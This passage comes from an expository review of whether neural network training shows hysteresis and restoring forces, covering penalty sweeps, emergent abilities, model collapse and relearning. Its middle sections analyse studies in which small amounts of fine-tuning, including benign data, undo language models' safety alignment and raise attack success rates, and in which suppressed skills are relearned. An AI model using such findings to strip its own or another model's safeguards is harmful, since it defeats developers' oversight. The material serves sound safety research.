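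The three-weight equation explains the gap between the two sweeps. A network with inherited weights is already in the useful state and stays there until the fold at β = 0.351. A fresh network starts from random weights and collapses if they put it below the ridge. The ridge rises with β, so more and more fresh networks collapse as β approaches the fold. Ziyin and Ueda's threshold is instead the β at which zero becomes the state with the lowest total loss, about 0.295 in this example. Gradient descent follows the local slope, so a network can stay in the useful state past that point, and the inherited sweep therefore jumps at a higher β than their threshold.

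*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) extends the theory to linear networks with many inputs and outputs. Each independent pattern in the data has its own threshold, so as the penalty rises the network loses the patterns one at a time, weakest first. It loses each pattern continuously if it has one hidden layer and abruptly if it has more.

### Bringing the penalty back down

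In the three-weight equation, the hysteresis loop has no return jump because zero stays stable down to β = 0. Relaxing the penalty therefore does not restore a collapsed network. Only noise or new random weights can return it to the useful side of the ridge.

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this in 2026 with a linear network of 170 weights and data containing two patterns. They trained it at β = 0.361, just above the point where it loses the weaker pattern, and then continued from those weights at a lower penalty. The network took about 5,500 passes through the data to recover the weaker pattern, which it did abruptly. Networks trained from fresh weights at that lower penalty reached the better state in about ten passes. When the starting network had lost both patterns, full recovery took more than 10,000 passes.

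Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the trapped networks' eventual escape to the randomness of training. Each update uses a small random batch of the data, which adds noise to the weight changes, and a rare run of this noise can carry the weights over the ridge. Chemists describe slow reactions in the same way. The theory implies that the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate (the size of each update). Across five learning rates, with 50 seeds at each, a straight line fitted the results with an R² of 0.991. Ersoy and Wiesner propose the same mechanism for grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after fitting its training data.

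This experiment comes closer to hysteresis than the other penalty experiments, but the loop is incomplete. It raised the penalty above the threshold and lowered it back below, keeping the weights, and the trapped networks took several hundred times as long as fresh ones to reach the better state. The main text gives the lower penalty as 0.32 and a figure caption gives it as 0.03. The difference matters because, under the formula, the better state is the deeper one only below about 0.295. The paper also describes a gradual sweep that found thresholds at 0.36 and 0.42, but the penalty rises during that sweep in one appendix and falls in another. Plotting sweeps in both directions together would remove the doubt.

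The jumps also occur in nonlinear networks. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 128 units to recognise handwritten digits, then raised the penalty from zero while keeping the weights. The error rose in five main jumps, and at each one the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from separately trained weights traced almost identical curves. Results near a threshold therefore vary among networks trained from scratch at each setting but agree among networks that keep their weights as the penalty rises. This agreement is expected if each network that keeps its weights starts in the good state and stays there until that state disappears. As before, the experiment only raised the penalty and never lowered it.

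An engineering study that both raised and lowered the weight of a penalty during training found no hysteresis. In *Unsupervised Neural-Implicit Laser Absorption Tomography for Quantitative Imaging of Unsteady Flames*, Molnar, Xia and colleagues (2025) fitted networks to simulated readings from 32 laser beams, so that each network gave the temperature and water vapour at every point in a flame. The penalty discouraged rough, implausible images. They trained ten networks at a penalty weight of 10⁻⁸ throughout. For twenty others, they switched to that weight halfway through training, raising it from 10⁻¹⁰ for ten and lowering it from 10⁻⁶ for the other ten. The switched networks quickly joined the path of those trained at 10⁻⁸ throughout and headed for the same end point.

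The design is right for testing hysteresis because the same weights went through the change and approached the final setting from both sides. It covers only one final setting, though, so it could have missed two stable states that exist only over a narrow range of penalties. The penalty also acted on the roughness of the output, not the size of the weights, so there is no reason to expect the ridge that the w² term produces. The result rules out a lasting effect from every past setting, but it is compatible with a fold under a different penalty.

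### The dispute over emergent abilities

For larger models, the usual control parameter is scale, meaning the number of weights or the computing power used in training. Average error on text falls smoothly as scale grows, but scores on some tasks stay near zero over a wide range and then rise sharply. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called these abilities "emergent", and many readers thought the sharp rises marked the point at which a model becomes large enough to learn something new.

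Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. Suppose a task has 40-digit answers, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, gets 1.5 per cent of the answers right. At 95 per cent per digit the score is 13 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 67 per cent. The score jumps even though the underlying skill improves steadily, and a measure that gives partial credit would show a gradual improvement.

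Both sides mostly argued from curves with only one or a few training runs at each scale. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) instead trained small language models from hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the other, they learned to count over sequences of up to 30 items and were tested on sequences of 60. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with one cluster of models that succeeded on the longer problems and another that failed.

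That changes how to read a curve with a single run per size. As the models grew wider or deeper, the most common result on addition jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Over the same range, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and the average score among those runs mostly did too. On counting, Zhao and colleagues could pick out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost linearly, even though both used the same data and settings. The average over all counting runs even fell as size grew over some ranges, because fewer runs succeeded and not because the successful runs got worse.

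The addition results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst token in each answer. So Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation does not cover these cases. The results give only limited support to the idea of a fixed critical size. A minimum does exist, since no single-layer model managed the longer sums, however wide it was, and successes first appeared at three layers or, when width varied, at two attention heads (units that select which earlier tokens to draw on). But the size at which most runs succeed is larger, and a curve drawn from one run at each size may jump at either point or anywhere between.

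Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so for a more realistic test Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced only the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained all the weights on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. They used 80 different sets of random weights for each mixture. The table gives the results for the model with half a billion weights.

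| Share of exam questions in the training mix | Result across the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% accuracy |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or above |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the gap between the clusters mainly reflects format. Models in the lower cluster failed to give a valid answer choice at all. The two groups also appeared in a continuous measure of loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster for the 10 per cent mix (p < 0.001). A version with 1.5 billion weights scored around the guessing level or better in every run on the same mix. These 80 runs share nearly all of their starting weights, so they are less independent than runs from scratch. That makes the split more striking, because randomness in a small part of the network was enough to cause it.

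### Skills that arrive at random times

Networks that cluster at failure when training ends might be stuck, or they might just be learning late. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed runs over the course of training. They used Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. One test gave the model a sequence of numbers followed by a partial repeat, and measured whether its most probable next token continued the repeat correctly.

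In each run examined, the probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing of this rise varied widely between seeds of the same model size. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights, while some of the smaller models had not learned it when training ended after 143,000 steps. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate, since ten successes out of ten are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as low as 74 per cent.

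Baherwani and colleagues also found that, at the jump, some attention heads switched from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the relevant earlier tokens. When the researchers copied the later attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the model saved just before the jump, that model recovered most of the later performance. In a separate experiment with small artificial tasks, they pushed a network's attention towards the correct pattern from the start, and it learned smoothly and almost at once, without the long plateau. The delay thus seems to come from the time it takes to find a sparse pattern by chance, which need not involve a restoring force that holds the network on the plateau.

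Runs can fall into two clusters simply because they acquire a skill at random times. Suppose every run has the same small chance of acquiring a skill at each step, takes 200,000 steps on average to do so, and never loses it. After 143,000 steps, 51 per cent of runs have the skill, and after 500,000 steps, 92 per cent do. The earlier results are split almost evenly, even though every run would eventually acquire the skill. Baherwani and colleagues checked that a model which had learned a task did not later revert, so success seems to last under continued training. A fixed training budget can't show whether failure also lasts, and this limitation applies to the failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiments too.

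### The same curve in both directions

Even if both clusters were permanent, they would not be two states that one system moves between as scale changes. If two researchers each trained 80 networks at each of six depths, using the same seeds but with one starting from the shallowest and the other from the deepest, they would get the same 480 networks and the same curve, because nothing carries over from one network to the next.

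Each point on a chart of these results is a separately trained network, though a line joining the points for one seed can suggest a single model that grows. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. A jump in the line from the lower cluster to the upper one therefore means that two unrelated networks landed in different clusters.

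The line can also appear to fall back. Suppose one model is trained at each of five sizes, where the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. In about 41 per cent of such series, at least one model lacks the skill although a smaller one has it. This happens by chance, though it could be mistaken for a system tipping back to its old state. Another run at the same size would probably learn the skill.

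Two clusters can still hint at what happens within one training run. If fresh networks with the same settings settle into different outcomes and stay there, each network's loss probably has at least two local minima. This happened near the threshold in Ersoy and Wiesner's first experiment.

### Spread between runs without any slowing

Bimodal results also imitate one of the standard warning signals. Score each run as 1 if it learns the skill and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of success. The mean score is p. A success is 1 − p away from the mean and a failure is p away, so the variance is

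p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.0475 when p is 0.05, rises to a maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5, and falls back to 0.0475 when p is 0.95. If the clusters lie at accuracies of 0 and 80 per cent, the standard deviation between runs rises from 17 points to 40 and then falls back to 17.

The variance rises fivefold because the proportion of random starts that lead to each outcome changes. Independent runs have no recovery rate, so the formula for a lake, in which variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate, does not apply to them. An analyst who saw only the rising half might use that formula and infer that recovery had become five times slower and that a fold was near.

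The same mistake is possible when using Clarke and colleagues' method, which infers a system's stability from the spread across many copies. Their forest patches persist, and each is assumed to fluctuate around its own stable state, so slower recovery widens the spread. With freshly trained networks, most of the spread near a threshold comes from which cluster each network fell into. Examining each cluster separately can distinguish the two causes, because slower recovery would widen the cluster of successes, whereas a change in p would leave each cluster as narrow as before. Another check is whether neighbouring runs are correlated after the expected success rate at each setting is subtracted. They should not be if nothing carries over between runs.

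Variation between fresh runs can mislead even when there is a real fold. In the three-weight equation, suppose starting weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, a range chosen only for illustration. A run succeeds if it starts above the ridge.

| Penalty β | Ridge | Recovery rate in the useful state | Share of fresh runs that succeed, p | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 1.72 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
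| 0.20 | 0.26 | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The variance between fresh runs peaks at β ≈ 0.23, well below the fold at β = 0.351, where the useful state disappears. The position of the peak depends on the choice of starting weights. By β = 0.35 the variance has dropped to less than a quarter of its maximum, while a network already in the useful state recovers about 30 times more slowly than at β = 0.10. The drop in variance could therefore be mistaken for a sign that the useful state is safe when it is about to disappear.

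## Experiments that disturb one trained model

A finished model's weights stay fixed, so any damage to them remains until someone trains the model further. The data used in that training then partly determine how the model behaves. When researchers report that a model returned to its earlier behaviour, they may have found a restoring force or taught the model that behaviour again. Telling these apart requires knowing which behaviour the training data favoured in each experiment.

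### The elasticity argument

Developers use a comparatively small amount of further training, often called alignment, to make a pretrained model safe and helpful. A small amount of fine-tuning can undo this alignment. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this fragility to "elasticity", models' tendency to revert to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*.

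Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. A model that gives the next token a probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a text well also compresses it well. They represent each dataset as a tree of token sequences and assume that a model of limited size can store only the top layers. A model fitted to several datasets at once stores an average of their trees, weighted by the size of each dataset. Adding a small third dataset to a large pretraining set and a small alignment set worsens the fit to both. When the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly k times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

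They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both springs, and the softer one stretches more. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, nearly all the stretching happens in the alignment spring.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In ordinary fine-tuning, only the new data generate updates, so any remaining pull from pretraining must come through the weights it produced. The theorem does not describe how that would happen.

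In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' answers (the inverse path) and earlier copies on later copies' answers (the forward path). With Llama2-7B and a set of general instructions, the training loss between the first and third copies was 0.167 on the inverse path and 0.235 on the forward path. The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models of 7 to 13 billion weights and three datasets, although in the closest comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The consistency is impressive, but the two paths use different text. If the earlier copies write more predictable answers, that alone will make the inverse loss lower.

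The term "rebound" comes from the second experiment. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 to 2,000 negative examples, either unfavourable reviews or unsafe answers. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, scores initially fell faster in the larger models. Scores for TinyLlama, a small model, also initially fell faster when it had been pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

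### Why rebound is not a spontaneous return

In the rebound experiment, the negative examples push the model in the direction it falls, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would have fallen without them.

A formula from Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, makes it possible to see how much of the rebound needs any memory of pretraining. Their alignment score, S, is the probability that a model gives an acceptable answer, with a second model as the judge. For answers one token long, and on the simplifying assumption that training on one token does not directly alter the scores of others, one training step changes S by

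ΔS = η S(1 − S) × [D − S·N₊ + (1 − S)·N₋]

Here η is the learning rate. D is the driving force, which measures how much more the training data resemble the model's acceptable answers than its unacceptable ones. The other two terms make up what Huang and colleagues call the rebound force. N₊ measures how narrow the model's range of acceptable answers is. It is 1 if the model always uses the same acceptable answer and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten. N₋ does the same for unacceptable answers.

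The formula for the rebound force does not include the pretrained model and depends only on the model's present answers. The force is zero when S·N₊ equals (1 − S)·N₋. If both kinds of answer are equally narrow, that happens at S = 0.5, whether the model gave acceptable answers 10 or 90 per cent of the time before alignment. If the training data are a fair sample of the model's own answers, the driving force cancels the rebound force, so S stays where it is on average. The rebound force is best read as one half of an ordinary training update, which always moves a model from what it now predicts towards what the data contain.

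The formula also reproduces the shape of the rebound curve. If there is one safe answer and one unsafe answer, and the data contain only the unsafe one, the expression reduces to −2ηS²(1 − S). The score falls at a rate of 0.16η when S is 0.9, about 0.30η when S is two-thirds and 0.02η when S is 0.1. A steep drop can therefore level off without any pull from pretraining, because the decline slows once the model has learned most of what it can from the negative examples.

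The worse final scores of models with more positive training still need an explanation, but it could be general practice at writing reviews rather than elasticity. A model that has already trained on 10,000 favourable film reviews may learn to write unfavourable ones sooner because both are film reviews. Training another group on 10,000 neutral reviews first would test this.

Huang and colleagues tested base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made models misbehave on unrelated questions, and a few steps of training on good advice then largely removed the misbehaviour. Training on unsafe examples undid safety training about as readily. In both cases the second dataset taught the opposite of the first.

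### Recovery under ordinary training

A fairer test of a restoring force would disturb a model and then resume its ordinary training, using data that favor neither state. Huang and colleagues came close to this. They fine-tuned their models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, then gave them safety training, then returned to Alpaca, after which the models' safety scores fell. This resembles the non-recovery test of Schröder and colleagues. The safety training was the disturbance, and resuming ordinary training removed at least part of its effect, which is evidence against a second stable state at the safer level.

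Huang and colleagues found that models that had learned one fixed refusal sentence lost their safety faster than models that had learned refusals in ten styles, even at equal safety scores. This agrees with the formula, because a single fixed sentence makes N₊ as large as possible. The support is indirect, since the researchers could not measure the forces themselves in models of this size.

Harmless data can also undo alignment in finished commercial-style models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. They chose the examples in three ways based on each example's gradient, which indicates how strongly training on it would change the weights.

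| Training examples | Successful attacks on Qwen | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | – | 0 |
| Gradients near the median | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The distances are divergences between the models' output probabilities. Training on examples with large gradients left the model closest to its pretrained behaviour and furthest from its aligned behaviour, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same order. Bach and colleagues take this as evidence for elasticity. But the rise in successful attacks ranged from 3.7 to 16.3 percentage points depending on which 3,000 examples they used, so the strength of the pull towards pretrained behaviour depends on the training data, whereas a spring's stiffness is a fixed property of the spring. The examples with the largest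 gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, to which the aligned model would have given long answers. Training on many short answers teaches the model to answer briefly, and some of its safety training is apparently lost along with its longer style.

Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples push the weights themselves back towards their pretrained values. In the final layer they did so slightly more than other examples, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41 depending on the model and the part of the layer. In the middle layers there was no difference.

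### Equal scores with different histories

Huang and colleagues showed that two models with the same score can respond differently to the same further training, so S is not a state variable. They trained models towards some behaviour for 128 to 1,024 steps, reversed the training until the score was back at its original level, and then repeated the first training. In the safety and sentiment experiments, the score had to return to within half a percentage point of the original before the repeat began. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the model learned the second time, an effect they call rehearsal priming.

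Their formula shows how models with the same score can still differ. Suppose two models each give a safe answer half the time and otherwise give the same unsafe answer. One model's safe answers are spread evenly over ten phrasings, while the other's all use the single phrasing found in the training data. The bracketed term in the formula is 0.55 for the first model and 1 for the second, so the second learns almost twice as fast from the same starting score. Reversed training can restore the proportion of safe answers without restoring the earlier mixture of phrasings.

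Huang and colleagues looked for such traces by measuring the probability that the models assigned to the text from the first training stage, once the models' scores had returned to the original level. The table gives the average log-probability per token for one of three seeds of Gemma-2-2B. Higher (less negative) values mean the model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Steps in the first stage | 0 (original model) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
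|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Favourable reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Harmful advice | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, the typical token of the safe answers was still about 40 per cent more probable than in the original model, which had been through neither stage. Part of that increase may come from the reversal stage, because it used the same prompts and that could itself make the safe answers more predictable. The rise of about 12 per cent between 128 and 1,024 steps is clearer evidence, because all of those models went through both stages.

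Rehearsal priming is a form of path dependence because a model's past training changes how it learns. It would count as hysteresis only if the traces also survived long training under fixed conditions. The experiments did not test this, because they stopped the reversal as soon as the scores matched. All of them used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so they did not test reinforcement learning.

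### Two paths to one preference-training setting

*The Viscosity of Logic* uses the word "hysteresis" for the two groups of preference-trained models that finished at β = 0.01 with logic scores of +0.29 and −0.12. With five seeds, a paired t-test gives p = 0.032 for the difference, and a rank test, which uses only the order and sign of the differences, gives p = 0.0625. That is the lowest value a two-sided rank test can produce with five pairs, and it occurs only when all five differences have the same sign. The direction is therefore consistent, but five seeds can't establish much about the size of the difference.

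The logic score also rests on only three questions, two syllogisms and one about ordering. It averages how much more probable the right answer is than the wrong one under the model. In a single run at β = 0.01, the three results were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. A change of 1.2 on one question could therefore produce the whole difference of 0.41 between the groups. Scores for following a required format also fell, from −0.76 to −1.02 (p = 0.021), which makes it less likely that a fluke on one logic question explains the whole result.

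The larger problem is that the group with the worse score trained for twice as long. In the paper's main sweep, a model trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 scored −0.02 on logic. If a second stable state had held the models in place, their scores might have stayed near that level after β dropped to 0.01. They finished at −0.12, as one would expect if preference training gradually lowers logic scores at either setting. Because results vary so much between seeds, this comparison is only weak evidence about the cause. A proper test would train the groups for equally long and reach β = 0.01 from lower values as well as higher ones.

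The main sweep does not locate a fold either. It covered 13 values of β in three families of 7-billion-weight models, and each point started from a fresh copy of the base model, so nothing carried over between points. Only Mistral-7B, the model that also showed the path effect, changed sharply. Its logic score was positive at β values of 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 but slightly negative at 0.009. The positive scores were between 0.04 and 0.16, while the standard deviation across seeds at a nearby setting was about 0.13. LLaMA-2-7B's logic score stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly.

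### Relearning what a model seems to have lost

Psychologists have long measured hidden memory by how much less effort people need to relearn forgotten material than they needed to learn it the first time. The same method works on neural networks and allows a stricter control than rehearsal priming had.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, for example that the element of a place called Myrorak is zoridium. In a control condition, the model saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" equally often but never together. Both models then trained on about 3,000 other facts. After 100 steps of this training, Zhou copied the models and taught the copies the original fact. The model that had once known it needed about 0.7 fewer updates, a saving of about 18 per cent compared with the roughly four updates that a completely new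 fact required. A third model, which had learned a wrong element for Myrorak, had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering questions about Myrorak is unlikely to explain the saving.

The forgetting was only partial, since the model that had once learned a fact still favoured the right answer somewhat more than the control did when tested. The saving remained after statistical adjustment for that difference, but the evidence comes from only one model, artificial facts and three seeds.

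Zhou also observed something closer to a spontaneous return. The advantage of having learned a fact, measured in log-odds, shrank to about 0.4 after 75 to 125 steps of training on other facts. By step 250 it had grown back to between 1.1 and 1.5, even though the model never saw the original facts again. The restoring force therefore cannot have come from data about those facts. A plausible source is the similar form of the new facts. The weights may have still held the old facts while the abrupt switch to new ones disrupted how the model answers such questions in general. Practice on the new facts may then have repaired this ability and made the old facts accessible again.

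A speech recognition model can seem to lose its first language completely, yet relearn it faster than a model that never learned it. For *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted from abroad. After 4,000 updates in French, a model that had started with German predicted German text with 25.9 per cent accuracy, almost the same as the 25.4 per cent it reached with scrambled audio. Its French was as good as that of models trained only on French. When the researchers retrained it on German, it reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only models. It also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had switched from English to French, so the saving was mostly specific to German.

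The traces were concentrated in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process sound. When Plantinga and colleagues swapped those layers with a French-only model's, the difference in relearning speed shrank more than when they swapped higher layers. The traces also seemed to stop fading: after about 15,000 updates in French, the similarity between these layers and those of a German model levelled off above the similarity between ordinary French and German models. Training in French rewards performance in French, so if many settings of the lower layers work equally well for French, nothing pushes the model away from the setting it learned from German.

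### Networks that lose the ability to learn

A long training history can also slow later learning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each per turn. After each full cycle, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese would be new to the model in every test.

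Models with 5 million and 12 million weights learned Vietnamese less efficiently from the second cycle onwards. A model with 83 million weights improved at first and began to get worse after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, improved by more than 1.5 per cent before its own decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimiser's running averages at the start of each language, which leaves the weights themselves as the place where the change accumulated. They fitted the onset of the decline to a power law,

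T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token turns and P the number of weights, leaving out the table that represents individual tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by about 77 per cent. For 1 billion weights the law predicts an onset after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion after about 9 trillion. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the models they trained. They do agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, and who saw no consistent decline in 7-billion-weight models by 2 trillion.

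The decline also occurs without abrupt changes of language. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages lost some of their ability to learn, although the 27-million-weight model fell below its starting level later, after 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion. The cause remains unclear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and the behaviour of the attention heads, and none of these tracked the decline in every model.

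If researchers disturbed one network at intervals during a very long training run and timed each recovery, the recoveries might get slower because the network was learning less easily, even with no fold nearby. Researchers could distinguish this from the slowing that occurs near a fold by holding the control parameter still. Recoveries would then keep getting slower only if the network was still losing its ability to learn. Moving the parameter back would restore fast recovery only if the slowing came from approaching a fold.

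### What training afresh erases

Because these histories are stored in the weights, a new model trained from random weights should lack them, even if it behaves exactly like the old one. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model.

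All three models now behaved alike, but when they were trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained the language quickly, while the imitator with random starting weights learned it at about the same speed as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division instead. The formerly bilingual model's weights therefore still held something that its outputs did not reveal, and a model trained from random weights to imitate those outputs did not acquire it.

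Training a new network from scratch to imitate a teacher does not remove skills that still show in the teacher's answers. Lee and colleagues also used teachers whose unwanted skills they had suppressed by standard methods, which is closer to what a developer could do in practice. One method left its teacher with 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division, and another with 1.3 per cent. The network that imitated the first teacher resisted relearning less well than the one that imitated the second, though still better than its own teacher. Some traits can also pass to a new model through generated data.

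Lee and colleagues tested intermediate steps between keeping all of a model's weights and replacing them all. They shrank a suppressed model's weights by some fraction, added a little random noise, and then trained the damaged model to imitate its undamaged version. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the fraction. In the arithmetic experiment, it improved little until the fraction reached about 0.55. At the strongest setting, the models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and used 60 to 80 per cent as much compute.

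Shrinking the weights and adding noise is also one of the remedies Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest for networks that have lost the ability to learn, though nobody has yet shown that it works for the kind of decline they found. If it does, it would remove both a network's hidden head start on old material and its handicap on new material. Full retraining from random weights necessarily removes both, along with any low-performing state that trapped the old weights, as in the penalty sweeps.

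## Experiments that train each generation on the last one's output

A network trained from scratch can still learn from text or images that an older network produced. Several groups have studied this by training a model on real data, generating examples with it, mixing some of these with real data, training the next model on the mixture, and repeating. In this setup, the training data can serve as the state.

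When each generation trains on little or no real data, quality and variety usually decline, which researchers call model collapse. Common patterns take up more and more of the output, and rare ones disappear. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's outputs contain a certain phrase and the next model trains on 100 outputs. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of the 100 contains the phrase. The next model then can't learn it, and neither can any later model unless data from outside the loop contains it.

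### How real data restores a disturbed model

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that the loop is stable if the model fits the real data well enough and the mixture contains enough real data. Their condition is

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

λ is the number of synthetic examples per real example. The other symbols describe the best model, whose weights would give real data the highest average log-probability if data were unlimited. ε is the distance between this model's outputs and the real data, which is above zero if no setting of the weights reproduces the data exactly. α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the weights move away from their best values, in the direction where it worsens least. L limits how much this sharpness can differ between two examples, per unit of distance between them.

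The best model is a fixed point of the loop, which means that retraining leaves it unchanged. Real data favour the best weights by definition, and a model's own outputs favour the weights that produced them, so neither pulls the weights away. If the weights are slightly off, the synthetic data hold them where they are while the real data pull them back. Each round multiplies the error by at most

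q/(1 − q), where q = λ(1 + Lε/α)

This factor is an upper limit on the slope in the generation map, and it is below 1 only if q is below 1/2. (The paper's conclusion misstates the condition as q < 1.)

If Lε/α is 0.2, then q is 1.2λ, and the condition allows λ up to about 0.42, or roughly 29 synthetic examples in every 100. At λ = 0.2, at most 32 per cent of an error survives each round. At λ = 0.4, up to 92 per cent may survive, so halving the error could take nearly nine rounds.

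The condition is sufficient for stability but can be much stricter than necessary, as a very simple model shows. Let the model be a single number, x, that estimates an average whose true value is m. With unlimited data, the next estimate is the average of the mixture, (m + λx)/(1 + λ). Its slope with respect to x is λ/(1 + λ), which is the synthetic share of the data. The slope is 0.29 at λ = 0.4 and only 0.5 at λ = 1, where the theorem guarantees nothing. It reaches 1 only when the mixture contains no real data. The slope is also the same at every x, so this loop can't have a fold.

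Bertrand and colleagues tested their theory on image generators, including diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing it in small steps. Each round, they kept all the real images and added new synthetic ones. A diffusion model trained on 50,000 small photographs of objects and animals remained stable at every λ from 0 to 1. One trained on 70,000 photographs of faces was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. When they used synthetic images alone, quality deteriorated in every case.

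Neither the theorem nor these experiments covers training from scratch. If several nearby settings of the weights fit the mixture well, the theorem assumes that training chooses the one closest to the previous weights. In the experiments, each round resumed from the previous network. In the paper's words, this amounts to "finetuning the model rather than retraining from scratch". A network started from new random weights might settle elsewhere, as some of Ersoy and Wiesner's did near the threshold in their penalty experiments.

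Collapse doesn't require inherited weights. Bertrand and colleagues note that in 2023 Alemohammad and colleagues observed it in generators retrained from scratch each round, while Shumailov and colleagues observed it in models they fine-tuned.

### Fresh data corrects errors, while a growing pool dilutes them

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analysed a loop in which only data passes from one generation to the next. A fraction r of each generation's training data is fresh real data, and the rest comes from the previous model. Diffusion models usually stop removing noise slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable. Even a perfectly trained model therefore produces a slightly blurred copy of its training data, and the next model blurs it again.

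They proved that this process has exactly one limiting distribution. A fraction r of the limit is real data blurred once, r(1 − r) is real data blurred twice, and so on. With r = 0.5, the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Each generation multiplies the distance to the limit by at most

√(1 − r) × e^(−t/2)

where t measures how early the noise removal stops. If t is close to zero, the distance halves in about 13 generations or fewer at r = 0.1, and in two or fewer at r = 0.5.

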